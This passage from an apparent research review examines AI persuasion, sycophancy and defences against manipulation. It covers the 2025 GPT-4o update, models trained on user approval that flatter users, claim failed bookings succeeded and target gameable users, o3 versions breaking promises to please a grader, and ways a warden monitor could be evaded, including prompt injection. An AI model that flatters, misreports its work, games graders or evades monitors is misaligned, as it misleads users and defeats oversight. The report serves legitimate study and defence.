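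Schoenegger and colleagues found that AI can also persuade better than people who are paid for success. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, then recruited stronger opponents, including four world champion debaters. The debaters chose the issues and prepared for about eight hours, but AI still moved people's views by 4.6 percentage points more than they did. AI was also better than professional fundraisers at persuading people to donate to Save the Children. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus, and a conversation with AI raised the average donation by 21p, compared with 7p for the fundraisers.

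The AI wrote 294 words per reply, while the debaters wrote 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones.

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) found that AI could strengthen belief in conspiracy theories as well as weaken it. Telling the model to use only accurate information greatly reduced its ability to mislead. But this safeguard would do less against selective emphasis, which the chatbots in the eBook experiment used far more than false claims.

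### Whether personal data helps

Personal agents know far more about their users than the AI in these experiments did, and researchers disagree about how much that knowledge helps with persuasion. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) presents one of the most cited results, from an earlier study by Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and two colleagues, as evidence that personalisation is decisive. In that study, GPT-4 with personal data had 81.2% higher odds of persuading someone than a human without personal data. The figure combines the benefit of the data with the benefit of using GPT-4, so it can't show how large either one is.

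Personalisation has a much smaller effect when the same AI argues with and without the person's data. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tried three methods. The simplest gave the model a person's starting opinion and their reasons for it, and the other two also used nine facts such as age and party. On average, personalisation added 0.43 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method added more than one point. An experiment with a warden, a second AI that privately warns the user of manipulation, found no detectable effect of personalisation.

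However, Akbulut and colleagues cite Matz and colleagues, who found that AI messages matched to a person's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive than generic ones. *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2025) describes a similar result for political advertisements matched to personality, although the effect on each person was small.

These results may be compatible. Matz and colleagues tested written messages, which can be adapted to the reader only by using a profile. In a conversation, people reveal what matters to them, so a profile may add little. Personal data may also be more useful for selling products than for arguing about policies. An agent could use the fact that someone sleeps badly before early meetings to sell them a sleep tablet, but their age and party are little help in choosing which facts on rail funding will convince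 them.

Memory may affect what people disclose more than what they believe. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people discussed relationships with a chatbot every day for five days. One group's chatbot had access to earlier conversations, another's had a summary of a long questionnaire, and the third's had no information about them. People felt closer to the chatbot and found it more useful as the days passed, but personalisation did not make these feelings grow faster. After the first session, people in both personalised groups were less inclined to take the chatbot's advice. The instructions to personalise may have made it sound presumptuous. Remembering too much can't be the reason, since the memory group's chatbot had no earlier conversations to draw on yet.

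People also revealed more about themselves each day, and the amount grew fastest when the chatbot remembered them. An agent with a memory may therefore incidentally collect personal information that could later be used to persuade them.

### What short trials can't show

Most of these participants talked to the AI only once, in a conversation arranged by researchers. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested persuasion in conditions closer to everyday use. First, 3,160 Americans spent four weeks getting used to a custom chatbot. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot covertly argued against their opinion of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the topic fitted the conversation. Another group used an ordinary chatbot, then had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

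Eight weeks of quiet persuasion moved opinions on basic income by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. The chatbot mentioned basic income in only 3.4% of the eight-week group's conversations, and 40% of that group never saw it mentioned. Even among those who did, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations, perhaps because a passing mention is much weaker than a whole conversation. The eight-week group was also slightly more likely to find the chatbot biased, and less willing to keep using it.

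This is good evidence that people shouldn't apply laboratory effects directly to everyday life. Tadepalli goes further and argues that there is no evidence of AI persuasion outside the laboratory. But the experiment is less reassuring about personal agents, because the chatbot had to wait for a suitable moment in the conversation. Someone who asks an agent to choose an insurance plan has already raised the subject, and the agent's recommendation will be the main part of the reply.

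Persuasion also fades. When Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, AI's effect on their views had fallen from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9. A voter may well have changed their mind back by election day, but fading matters less for purchases, because someone persuaded to sign a five-year loan still has to repay it after changing their mind.

None of these studies tested an agent that had worked for the same user for years. Such an agent would have the user's mailbox to draw on rather than nine facts about them. It could also learn from its record of what has worked on that user, as in Meta's sample note about short nudges after 10 pm. The personalisation experiments gave models information about who someone was or what they had said, but not about which earlier attempts to influence them had succeeded.

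Trust could matter as well. Hackenburg and colleagues note that their persuaders were strangers, and that existing relationships can make messages unusually effective. But someone who uses the same agent for years also has more time to notice bad advice.

Researchers could test part of this without harming anyone. They could recruit people who have used an agent for a year and have it recommend one of two equally good savings accounts, chosen at random. The agent would have access to its memories of the user for only half of these people. If more people in that half followed the recommendation, that would show that a long history with a user makes an agent more persuasive. The provider would have to cooperate, since outsiders can't switch these memories on and off.

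### How laboratories test for manipulation

In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, its rules for handling severe risks from new models. The new threshold covers models that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors in identified high stakes contexts", as quoted in Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists manipulation as one of four main risk areas, alongside weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and automated AI research. The manipulation results Google published with that model came from an earlier stage of Akbulut and colleagues' work.

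In March 2026 Google DeepMind still described the threshold as "exploratory". It seems hard to apply mechanically, because an odds ratio of 4.76 depends on how persuasive the cards were, and someone still has to decide how much change counts as substantial. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the April 2026 update, criticises the framework for relying on internal judgment with limited external accountability.

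The threshold also covers only severe harm. A company that steered millions of customers towards slightly worse insurance might stay well below it, because no single customer would lose much.

Other developers, including Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI, have mentioned manipulation or related risks in their public documents, according to Akbulut and colleagues. Google has released the study materials, so these companies or independent researchers could run the same tests on other models. Akbulut and colleagues recommend testing a model in each subject and country where people are likely to use it. For a personal agent, the tests should also include a version with months of access to the participant's accounts, because customers will eventually use that version.

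## Assistants trained on user approval and the GPT-4o update of April 2025

In Google DeepMind's studies, Gemini tried to change people's minds because researchers had told it to. An assistant can also learn to influence users without being told to, if its developer trains it on users' approval.

In this kind of training, called reinforcement learning, each reply's score combines several reward signals, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The signals can measure whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The developer decides how much each signal counts.

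Suppose a user asks about putting their savings into a friend's restaurant. The assistant could reply frankly that the money would run out within a year, or it could flatter the user by calling the plan bold and suggesting a name for the restaurant. Users rate the reply within seconds, before anyone knows whether the restaurant will fail. If they give the flattering reply a thumbs-up more often, training will make the model more likely to praise the next plan too. This can happen even if no engineer intends it and the model has no desire to please.

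Users can become dependent on an assistant in the same way. If the developer rewards replies that bring users back the next day, training will favour those replies whether they give good advice or leave people feeling unable to make decisions alone.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, GPT-4o was the model behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. OpenAI released an update to the model on 24 and 25 April. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* retells a case from Bloomberg in which someone pretending to have an eating disorder asked ChatGPT for affirmations that celebrated hunger, and it wrote them.

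The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

This can happen even if the primary signal stays in place. Suppose the primary signal scores the frank reply about the restaurant at 0.8 and the flattering one at 0.6, while users rate the frank reply 0.5 and the flattering one 0.9. If user ratings make up 20% of the total, the frank reply wins, 0.74 to 0.66. If they make up 40%, the flattering reply wins, 0.72 to 0.68. OpenAI's accounts don't give the real weights, and the company called its diagnosis an "early assessment", so the new signal is a likely but unproven cause.

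OpenAI's standard tests of the new version generally looked good, as did an A/B test with a small number of users. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy, but the launch process included no test for it. OpenAI launched the update because users liked the model, and later called this decision "the wrong call".

The A/B test was a poor check on this problem because it relied on users' ratings, their preferences between replies and how much they used ChatGPT. A model that has learned to win approval should do well on all three.

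By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the update had gone wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then promised to test for sycophancy before each launch and to block a release for bad behaviour even when users like the model. It also planned to give hands-on testers more influence and to announce small updates. In a shorter account earlier that week, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would now weigh long-term satisfaction heavily.

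### Singling out the easiest users

The GPT-4o update flattered users fairly indiscriminately. An experiment the year before had produced behavior that was harder to notice. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on approval from users simulated by other language models.

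In one setting, the user wanted to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the assistant mentioned the error. After training, the assistant often claimed that the booking had succeeded, or tried to talk the user out of the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in this weather.

In another setting, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs or stealing. Williams and colleagues made some of these users "gameable", meaning they rewarded encouragement, and had the rest reward responsible advice. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage those users' harmful plans and to behave well with everyone else.

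The other 98% didn't outweigh them because training favours a model that can tell the two groups apart. Suppose a user gives 1 point to a reply they like and takes away 1 point for a reply they dislike. A model that always gives responsible advice averages 0.98 − 0.02, or 0.96. A model that encourages everyone averages −0.96. One that tells the two groups apart and gives each the replies it likes averages 1.

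The users' backgrounds originally implied that the gameable ones were gullible or too dependent on the therapist, which made them easy to identify. The result held without that clue, as long as something else distinguished them from the other users. A personal agent that reads someone's email would have many such clues.

Adding ordinary safety training did little to curb the therapist's harmful behavior, even when it made up as much as 75% of the training data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the data often helped more, but in the booking setting it led the assistant to replace lies about successful bookings with subtler attempts to discourage users. Standard sycophancy tests mostly failed to flag the trained models. When only 2% of users were gameable, the therapist scored about the same as before training.

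The experiment used small models and simulated users, in settings chosen because problems seemed likely. It shows that training on approval can produce targeted manipulation, but not how often this happens in commercial products. The booking result is the most relevant to personal agents, because their users rarely see whether each step succeeded. In Liu's benchmark, agents often reported a successful cancellation after failing to cancel, but the benchmark didn't test whether training on ratings was the cause.

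### When the user says goodbye

Companion apps offer friendship, romance or emotional support, and most of them earn more when people stay longer. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested how six apps respond when a user tries to leave. In 200 conversations per app, GPT-4o played the user, chatted for four exchanges and then said goodbye.

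PolyBuzz answered with emotional manipulation 59% of the time, Talkie 57%, Replika 31%, Character.ai 26.5% and Chai 13.5%. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, never did. The paper's headline average of 37% leaves out Flourish, and including it lowers the average to 31%.

The researchers then had 1,161 American adults chat with a companion for 15 minutes and say goodbye. Each person got one of six replies and could leave or continue for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read the same manipulative replies, or a neutral one, and rated from 0 to 100 how inclined they would be to stop using the app.

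| Reply to the goodbye | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds spent afterwards | Inclination to quit the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Demands an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| "I exist solely for you" | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |

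The most effective reply made people curious, and it was the only one that didn't reduce their goodwill toward the app. Greater enjoyment wasn't the reason people stayed. In about three-quarters of 250 conversations where someone wrote back after a manipulative reply, the person said again that they wanted to leave. In a further experiment, making people curious worked as well after five minutes of chat as after 15, so the effect doesn't depend on a long relationship.

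A company that chose among these replies by user retention would pick the curiosity hook, perhaps without anyone there seeing it as manipulation. But De Freitas and colleagues observed only what the apps wrote, so the manipulative replies could have come from training, the companies' instructions or characters that users had created. The audit found no manipulative replies from Flourish, which fits the idea that business incentives matter, but Flourish is only one app. Researchers could easily run the same audit on Muse, which Meta instructs to strengthen its relationship with the user.

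### Advice that takes the user's side

Sycophancy can also affect how people treat each other. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The researchers also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum's readers had judged every writer to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases.

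Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans to measure the effect on users. In two of them, people imagined being in one of the Reddit disputes and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds, and the chatbot was sycophantic for half of them.

After the live chats, people who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot felt more in the right, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and were half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes. Cheng and colleagues also found that, in messages to the other person, half of the participants who had received sycophantic advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the rest.

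People still rated the sycophantic replies as better, trusted the AI more and were 13% more inclined to use it again. Some called the AI "objective" or "fair". Telling people that a reply came from an AI lowered their opinion of the reply but did not reduce its effect on their judgement.

The comparison chatbot disapproved of what users had done, so the differences reflect both flattery and criticism. Cheng and colleagues had considered a neutral chatbot, but people often took neutral replies as approval. In the live chats, nobody knew who had been at fault, so some participants may have been right to feel justified. The experiments also measured intentions after one conversation, not whether friendships ended. The finding that participants preferred sycophancy is firmer, and a developer who trained a model on ratings or return visits would be training it on that preference.

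### Learning what the grader wants

Besides flattery, reinforcement learning may teach a model the more general habit of working out what will score well and doing it. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They studied versions of OpenAI's o3 that had no safety training, saved at different stages of training. In one example, a user asked a late version for a random odd number, but a stray block of text suggested that the automated process scoring the replies rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4.

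A model may recognise such a prompt as a test, so the researchers changed its beliefs by training it on invented documents. They made two copies of each version. One copy's documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and company leaders who wanted honesty. The other's described a grader that rewarded honesty and leaders who wanted the task finished. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needed to finish the task.

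| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The researchers also tested harmless questions of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks, where the grader's preference conflicted with the user's. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later versions followed the grader's preference more than earlier ones did, although on some tests the increase was small or uncertain.

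The study tested unfinished models on coding and honesty tasks, so it doesn't show that ChatGPT flatters people to please a grader. But it is a reason for caution about good test results. A model that is frank because it believes the grader wants frankness will pass a sycophancy test, but it may flatter users if it comes to believe that their ratings count instead. Højmark and colleagues think their method could measure other tendencies, and sycophancy would be an obvious choice.

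### Current scores and long memories

Newer models do better on several tests. Wizwand's *Sycophancy Evaluation on Offline Evaluation Set* lists a score of 14.5 for GPT-4o and 5.2 for the main version of its successor, GPT-5. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 averaged 1.77 and Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 1.60 on Anthropic's own scale from 1 to 10. Lower scores are better on both tests.

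An Anthropic analysis quoted by Willison (2026) found sycophancy in 9% of conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. The Russian magazine TechInsider reports a Stanford study in which language models' tendency to agree with users grew, even as nearly half of their known weaknesses faded, on average 16 months after researchers first described them. Tests may disagree about whether sycophancy is declining because they measure different things, since a model can flatter users less and still take their side in a quarrel.

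These scores are also weak evidence of how an agent will behave after working for the same person for a year. OpenAI has seen cases in which ChatGPT's memory made the effects of sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence that memory generally does this. An agent might remember that its user reacted badly to a warning about debt, and leave out the next one. Researchers have begun to build tests for this. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026), for example, presents a benchmark of lasting sycophancy in personal agents.

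Retention is an especially unreliable measure of a personal agent's value. The longer someone uses an agent, the more they would lose by switching to one that knows nothing about them, so they may stay even if its advice is mediocre. Good help can also reduce use, because someone whose agent has sorted out their debts has fewer reasons to consult it.

### What approval gets right

User approval is still useful evidence. As OpenAI points out, a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and users know things a paid rater doesn't, such as whether the restaurant their agent booked was closed. A developer that ignored its users' opinions would probably build a worse assistant, and perhaps a more paternalistic one.

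People also notice crude manipulation. Users complained about GPT-4o within days, and the clingiest farewells made people more inclined to quit the app. This gives companies a commercial reason to avoid the worst behaviour, but not to avoid the curiosity hook, which people didn't hold against the app.

Providers can also measure long-term outcomes, and Cheng and colleagues urge them to train for these as well as for immediate satisfaction. This should be easier with personal agents than with chatbots, because many of an agent's tasks have a result that someone can check. A provider could record whether a refund arrived, or ask a user six months later whether they would choose the same insurance plan again.

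Such measures are slow to collect and require monitoring more of the user's life. Users also can't judge options they never saw, so the provider would have to compare a sample of recommendations with the options the agent left out.

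## A second model that warns the user: the warden experiment

Users have little say in how a provider trains and instructs its agent, but they could have another AI model watch the conversation and warn them when the agent seems to be manipulating them. *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) calls this model a warden. In the paper's experiment, the warden cut a manipulative AI's success by more than half, but it also discouraged some people from following good advice.

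After each message from the assistant, the warden reads the conversation and either sends the user a private note or sends nothing. It can't see the assistant's private reasoning. Unlike the check that OpenAI runs before a dot acts, the warden can't block anything, so the user still decides.

The warden was an ordinary model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, with a page of instructions. Its job was to warn the user about false urgency, appeals to guilt, suspicious claims or pressure that grew after the user resisted, and to stay silent if its concerns were speculative. Each warning gave a risk level, followed by two or three sentences that included one concrete step the user could take.

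### Four decisions

Wachowiak and colleagues recruited 120 people online. Each person made four decisions with an AI's help, two with an honest assistant and two with an adversary. The adversary was a stronger Gemini model with a hidden goal. Some participants had a warden for all four decisions, and the others had none.

| Decision | The adversary's goal | Fall in the adversary's success with a warden | Effect of the warden when the assistant was honest |
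|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | The weaker of two candidates | 19 points | Fewer people chose the stronger candidate |
| File access | Access to the user's whole home folder, to build a simple website | 39 points | More people refused justified access, usually offering something narrower |
| Board pitch | The riskier of two business plans | 38 points | More people chose the better plan |
| Investment | A fund with a high broker's fee | 45 points | Fewer people chose the fund with the best expected return |

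Overall, people chose the worse option, which the adversary promoted, 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% with one. For hiring decisions alone, the drop could be due to chance. Some people would probably have chosen the worse option without any persuasion, so the adversary may not have caused all of the remaining 30.4%.

### An argument about two funds

In the investment scenario, the participant tries to earn the highest return by choosing among three simulated funds with an AI broker's help. Suppose the Anchor fund pays 200 tokens half the time and 80 otherwise, while Harbor pays either 110 or 140 with equal odds. (The names come from the study, but these payoffs are invented.) Anchor's average payoff, or expected value, is 140 tokens and Harbor's is 125, so the participant should choose Anchor over Harbor.

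According to the warden's note on one conversation, the participant had worked out the expected values and repeatedly defended Anchor. The broker kept returning to Harbor, playing down expected value and emphasizing the least and the most the fund could pay. Given the payoffs above, it could truthfully have said that Harbor never pays less than 110. That would be a good reason to choose Harbor for someone who can't afford a bad result, but this participant wanted the highest return. The warden warned that the broker was "persistently pushing for the Harbor fund" and advised the participant to "stick to your calculations".

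In another conversation, an honest broker recommended Anchor, and the warden again warned the participant that the broker was "consistently emphasizing Anchor" and had asked a leading question. But an honest adviser will also repeat a good recommendation, so persistence alone is weak evidence of manipulation. The first warning was better because it compared the broker's advice with the participant's goal.

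### When a warden is worth having

With honest assistants, the warden lowered the share of good decisions by an average of 8.6 percentage points. Whether it does more good than harm therefore depends on how many assistants are adversarial.

Suppose people have 1,000 conversations and 50 of them are with an adversary. The warden prevents about 17 bad decisions (35% of 50) and spoils about 82 good ones (8.6% of 950). If 200 of the conversations are with an adversary, it prevents 70 bad decisions and spoils 69 good ones. The break-even point is where the two are equal. If *p* is the share of advisers that are adversarial:

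35.0 × *p* = 8.6 × (1 − *p*), so *p* = 8.6 ÷ (35.0 + 8.6) ≈ 20%

This figure is rough because only about 240 conversations were with honest assistants. The 8.6 points could easily be off by ten in either direction, so the true break-even point might be close to zero or as high as a third.

The calculation also treats all mistakes as equally serious, though some were worse than others. Giving an untrustworthy program access to a home folder could expose every personal file on the computer. When the warden raised a false alarm about file access, users typically uploaded the particular file or pasted in the text instead of granting access. The study counts this as a failure for the honest assistant, but the user lost perhaps a minute. In the board pitch, the warden improved decisions even when the assistant was honest.

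The false alarms did more harm in the other two scenarios. In hiring, the warden often flagged ordinary discussion of a candidate's weaknesses as steering. In the investment scenario, it reinforced some people's worries about the worst case, which led them away from their assigned goal.

If giving in to an adversary does ten times as much harm as heeding a false alarm, the break-even share falls to 8.6 ÷ (350 + 8.6), or about 2.4%. Users can also turn a warden on only when they expect bias, for example when an assistant earns commission. The calculation applies less well to an agent that is slightly biased in every conversation, because the study tested only advisers that were honest or were instructed to persuade.

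### Simulated users and weaker wardens

To compare wardens at low cost, Wachowiak and colleagues built COAX-Bench, 14 scenarios in which a language model also plays the user. In one, a sales representative tries to sell a charity a $1,200 subscription when the $700 one is enough. They ran 16,212 simulations. In the main comparison, the adversary's success rate fell from 34.7% without a warden to 12.3% with one. Honest assistants' success rate also fell, by 14.8 percentage points, so the break-even share of adversarial assistants is about 40%, twice as high as in the study with people.

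The warden didn't have to be as capable as the adversary. Adversaries succeeded 13.5% of the time against a warden no stronger than the model playing the user, and 10.8% of the time against a warden as strong as themselves. Recognising a manipulative argument may be easier than producing one. Gemma 3 4B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, was one of the two wardens with the best balance between protection and false alarms.

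The explanations in the warden's notes seem to matter, because the adversary's success rate was 23 points higher when the warden could send only a fixed risk warning instead of full notes. But instructing the simulated user to be sceptical also worked well, and only some wardens did better.

The simulated users followed the warden's advice far more closely than real people did, especially against an adversary. Wachowiak and colleagues therefore recommend using the benchmark to compare wardens, not to estimate how easily people are manipulated.

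### Warning people before they start

The study with people had no group that received only a general warning, so it can't show how much the warden's notes added beyond one. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) tested such a warning on its own. Before a conversation about politics, some of the 3,208 American participants read a short paragraph saying that AI models can be prompted to persuade and may emphasise one side of an issue. This cut the change in their views by about 48%. Telling people which way the AI would argue, in addition to the warning, made no detectable difference.

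The warning did not significantly reduce people's trust in AI in general. But every AI in these experiments was trying to persuade, so it is unclear whether the warning would also make people dismiss sound advice from an honest one. People might also stop noticing a paragraph they see every day. Still, the warning costs almost nothing to show and works without access to the conversation, so people should let a warden read their messages only if it outperforms the warning.

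Teaching people to recognise specific tactics is more ambitious. Psychologists call this inoculation, because it exposes people to a weak form of manipulation so that they can resist a stronger one later. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) describes a field experiment that showed 90-second lessons to about 5.4 million YouTube users, and argues for teaching people about AI in the same way, by letting them experience its failures directly.

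In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026) compared lessons to live warnings of manipulation. Their 150 participants planned a trip to Paris and researched a presentation with a chatbot that followed a partly manipulative script. For some, an animated dog barked when a separate model detected manipulation.

| Protection | Followed the chatbot's manipulative recommendations |
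|---|---|
| None | 71.7% |
| A lesson beforehand | 60.0% |
| A lesson and a writing exercise beforehand | 59.3% |
| A live warning that users could dismiss | 53.7% |
| A live warning that required a written reply | 63.0% |

Only the dismissable warning had a statistically significant effect. Half of the unprotected group chose a hotel that cost more and was rated lower than the alternative, compared with 13% of people who got these warnings. With 30 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real benefit from the lessons. It suggests that a warning can be useful without interrupting people much. But in the group with dismissable warnings, the detector raised an average of four alarms per person at points where the script called for no manipulation.

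### Labelling or rewriting the message

A more detailed system, DISARM, highlights manipulative phrases, names the tactic and explains the hidden motive. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, tested it with 488 people who asked for advice from an AI with a harmful goal. Their beliefs moved an average of 15.3 points out of 100 towards that goal without DISARM and 3.3 points with it, a 78% reduction.

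This is close to a best case, because the labels came from the manipulative AI's own plan for each message, which a real user would never have. A model that classified the tactics from the text alone barely agreed with human readers, who agreed only moderately with each other. The warden also had only the text, but its job was easier in one respect, because it had to judge that something was wrong and suggest what to do, without matching each message to categories from a list of 17 tactics and five hidden motives, as the classifier did.

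Smith and colleagues worry that such a tool could become a "protective honeypot", making people feel safe enough to keep talking to an AI they should leave. Their participants had to send at least seven messages, so the study couldn't measure how many would have left. Even with the labels, 40.5% of users' messages contained no resistance.

Another approach is to rewrite the message before the user reads it. Volkova, Dupree and colleagues (2025), in *Proactive Defense*, describe a system that uses one model to identify persuasive techniques and another to remove them while trying to keep the information. The detectors were good at spotting appeals to authority and fear, but on red herrings they often scored below 0.20 on a scale where 1 means no misses and no false alarms. The researchers measured the effects of rewriting with software that scores a text's emotional and moral tone, so there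 is no evidence yet that it protects readers.

Rewriting also can't restore what the first message left out. If a chatbot describes a sponsored book in detail and its rivals in one flat sentence each, a second model can tone down the praise but can't add anything about the rivals unless it looks them up. Rewriting also prevents the user from judging the original, which a warden leaves in place.

### Letting an agent read the advertisements

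People could avoid much manipulation by having a personal agent visit shops and websites for them. *Are AI Agents interacting with Online Ads?* (2025) predicts that this will reduce people's exposure to advertising, since agents give more weight to facts such as price and availability than to emotional appeals.

Sellers can adapt, however. *Machine-Readable Ads* (2025) already advises advertisers to put important ads in the top left of a page, where agents look first, and to avoid video. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) proposes that agents pass websites' ads on to their users, but points out that agent providers have little reason to do this if they sell ads themselves. Users might therefore see the provider's ads instead of the websites'.

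Sellers can also influence the agent's choice directly. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, gave AI models pairs of closely matched headphones or coffee machines and added one sentence to one product's description, such as "Chosen by over 1,000 customers." They then raised that product's price until the model recommended it only half the time. The price increase shows how much the sentence is worth to the seller.

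When prices were equal, the models chose the product with the added sentence at least 95% of the time for each of six kinds of sentence, so all six looked equally strong. But the price premium the models would accept ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%, depending on the kind of sentence. Some of this may be reasonable, since popularity can be evidence of quality. However, one of the largest premiums came from saying that nine in ten buyers keep a product instead of saying that one in ten returns it, which is the same fact. Unlike the agents in Liu's booking tests, these models were not told to choose the cheapest suitable option.

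Ordinary website design can sway agents too. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) found that agents that use graphical interfaces respond to common nudges, including information about what other people do, even without prompt injection.

### Agents that follow bad advice

Outright bad advice can do more damage. In *Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2026), six recent models had to find a safe download, choose the best deal among real online listings that included a scam, or pick a secure fix for some software while a second AI sent them suggestions. When the second AI was malicious, the models' success rate fell by an average of 40.6 percentage points, and by 46.1 points in shopping. Models that did better without advice were not reliably better at resisting malicious advice. These averages are imprecise because the study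 used only 24 tasks, ten of them about shopping.

When the researchers asked the same models to rate a suggestion before acting on it, the models generally rated good advice above bad, but they didn't use that judgement when choosing what to do. Robinson and colleagues therefore wrote software that asks for a rating each time, keeps a running estimate of how useful the adviser is, and decides whether the agent should follow the suggestion. This largely restored the models' normal performance under malicious advice and kept most of the benefit of good advice. The results are also an argument for using wardens, since a warden's only job is to judge the advice.

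A manipulator may also be able to exploit what an agent knows about its user. In *AI Agents are Vulnerable to Radicalization*, Seckin, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) had a small model play 3,309 characters based on real survey answers, while a second agent tried to make the characters' views more extreme. This worked best when the second agent built on a belief the character already considered important. The model was playing a part, so the study doesn't show that a shopping agent would behave this way. But an agent that adopts its user's opinions could also become easier to influence through them.

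A warden that reads only an agent's answers may miss such influence. Jeong, Houmansadr and colleagues (2026) persuaded agents to change their position on an unrelated issue, then gave them research tasks. The agents spent 56% longer on web research and visited 16.3% more sites than a baseline, although their final reports could look normal. The main experiments used a very small model whose stated opinions often shifted even without persuasion, so a stronger agent might be much steadier.

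### Getting past the warden

The adversary's instructions in the warden study didn't mention a warden. A company that wanted to avoid warnings could test its sales pitch on the same model and revise it until the warnings stopped. The warden's instructions focus on pressure and other obvious tactics, but in Google DeepMind's policy studies, Gemini changed people's minds about as well when it used far fewer manipulative cues. The warden also has to read the adversary's messages, which could contain a prompt injection telling it to stay silent.

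For personal agents, the bigger problem is that the warden can't see what the agent leaves out of the conversation. If an agent suggests a $601 flight and doesn't mention the one for $91, there may be no pressure for the warden to detect. To catch the omission, the warden would need to see the agent's search results or run its own search. A user could give it that access, but would then have to trust two systems with the same data.

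It therefore matters who runs the warden. A provider that supplied both models could have the warden warn users about other companies' sales tactics but not the provider's own. Poonsiriwong and colleagues argue that independent auditors should check the warden as well as the chatbot, and that the warden should run on the user's device. Otherwise the company behind the warden could learn from thousands of conversations which users are easiest to steer. The good results for Gemma 3 4B suggest that running a warden at home is realistic, at least for spotting the kinds of manipulation in these scenarios.

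Even an independent warden influences its user. In the investment conversation, the warden told the participant which method of choosing to stick to, and so in effect recommended Anchor. Participants who had a warden rated their trust in it 3.9 out of 5. In the Watchdog study, the dismissable warnings changed people's choices but did not make them more likely to identify manipulative messages. People in the eBook experiment were also bad at this. Some Watchdog participants may have deferred to the dog instead of the chatbot. Poonsiriwong and colleagues describe such a monitor as "a second layer of persuasion", which a company could use to steer the people the monitor is supposed to protect.

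Wachowiak and colleagues could measure this risk by giving the warden a hidden goal of its own, such as steering people away from the fund that an honest broker recommends. The 8.6-point loss shows that mistaken warnings sometimes change people's decisions. A warden trying to mislead people would probably change more decisions.

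## Loyalty and access in law: the AI AGENT Act and Amazon v. Perplexity

If one company runs both an agent and the system that monitors it, both may serve that company's interests. In *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) propose giving people "agent advocates", which are personal agents that their users control and that serve only those users' interests.

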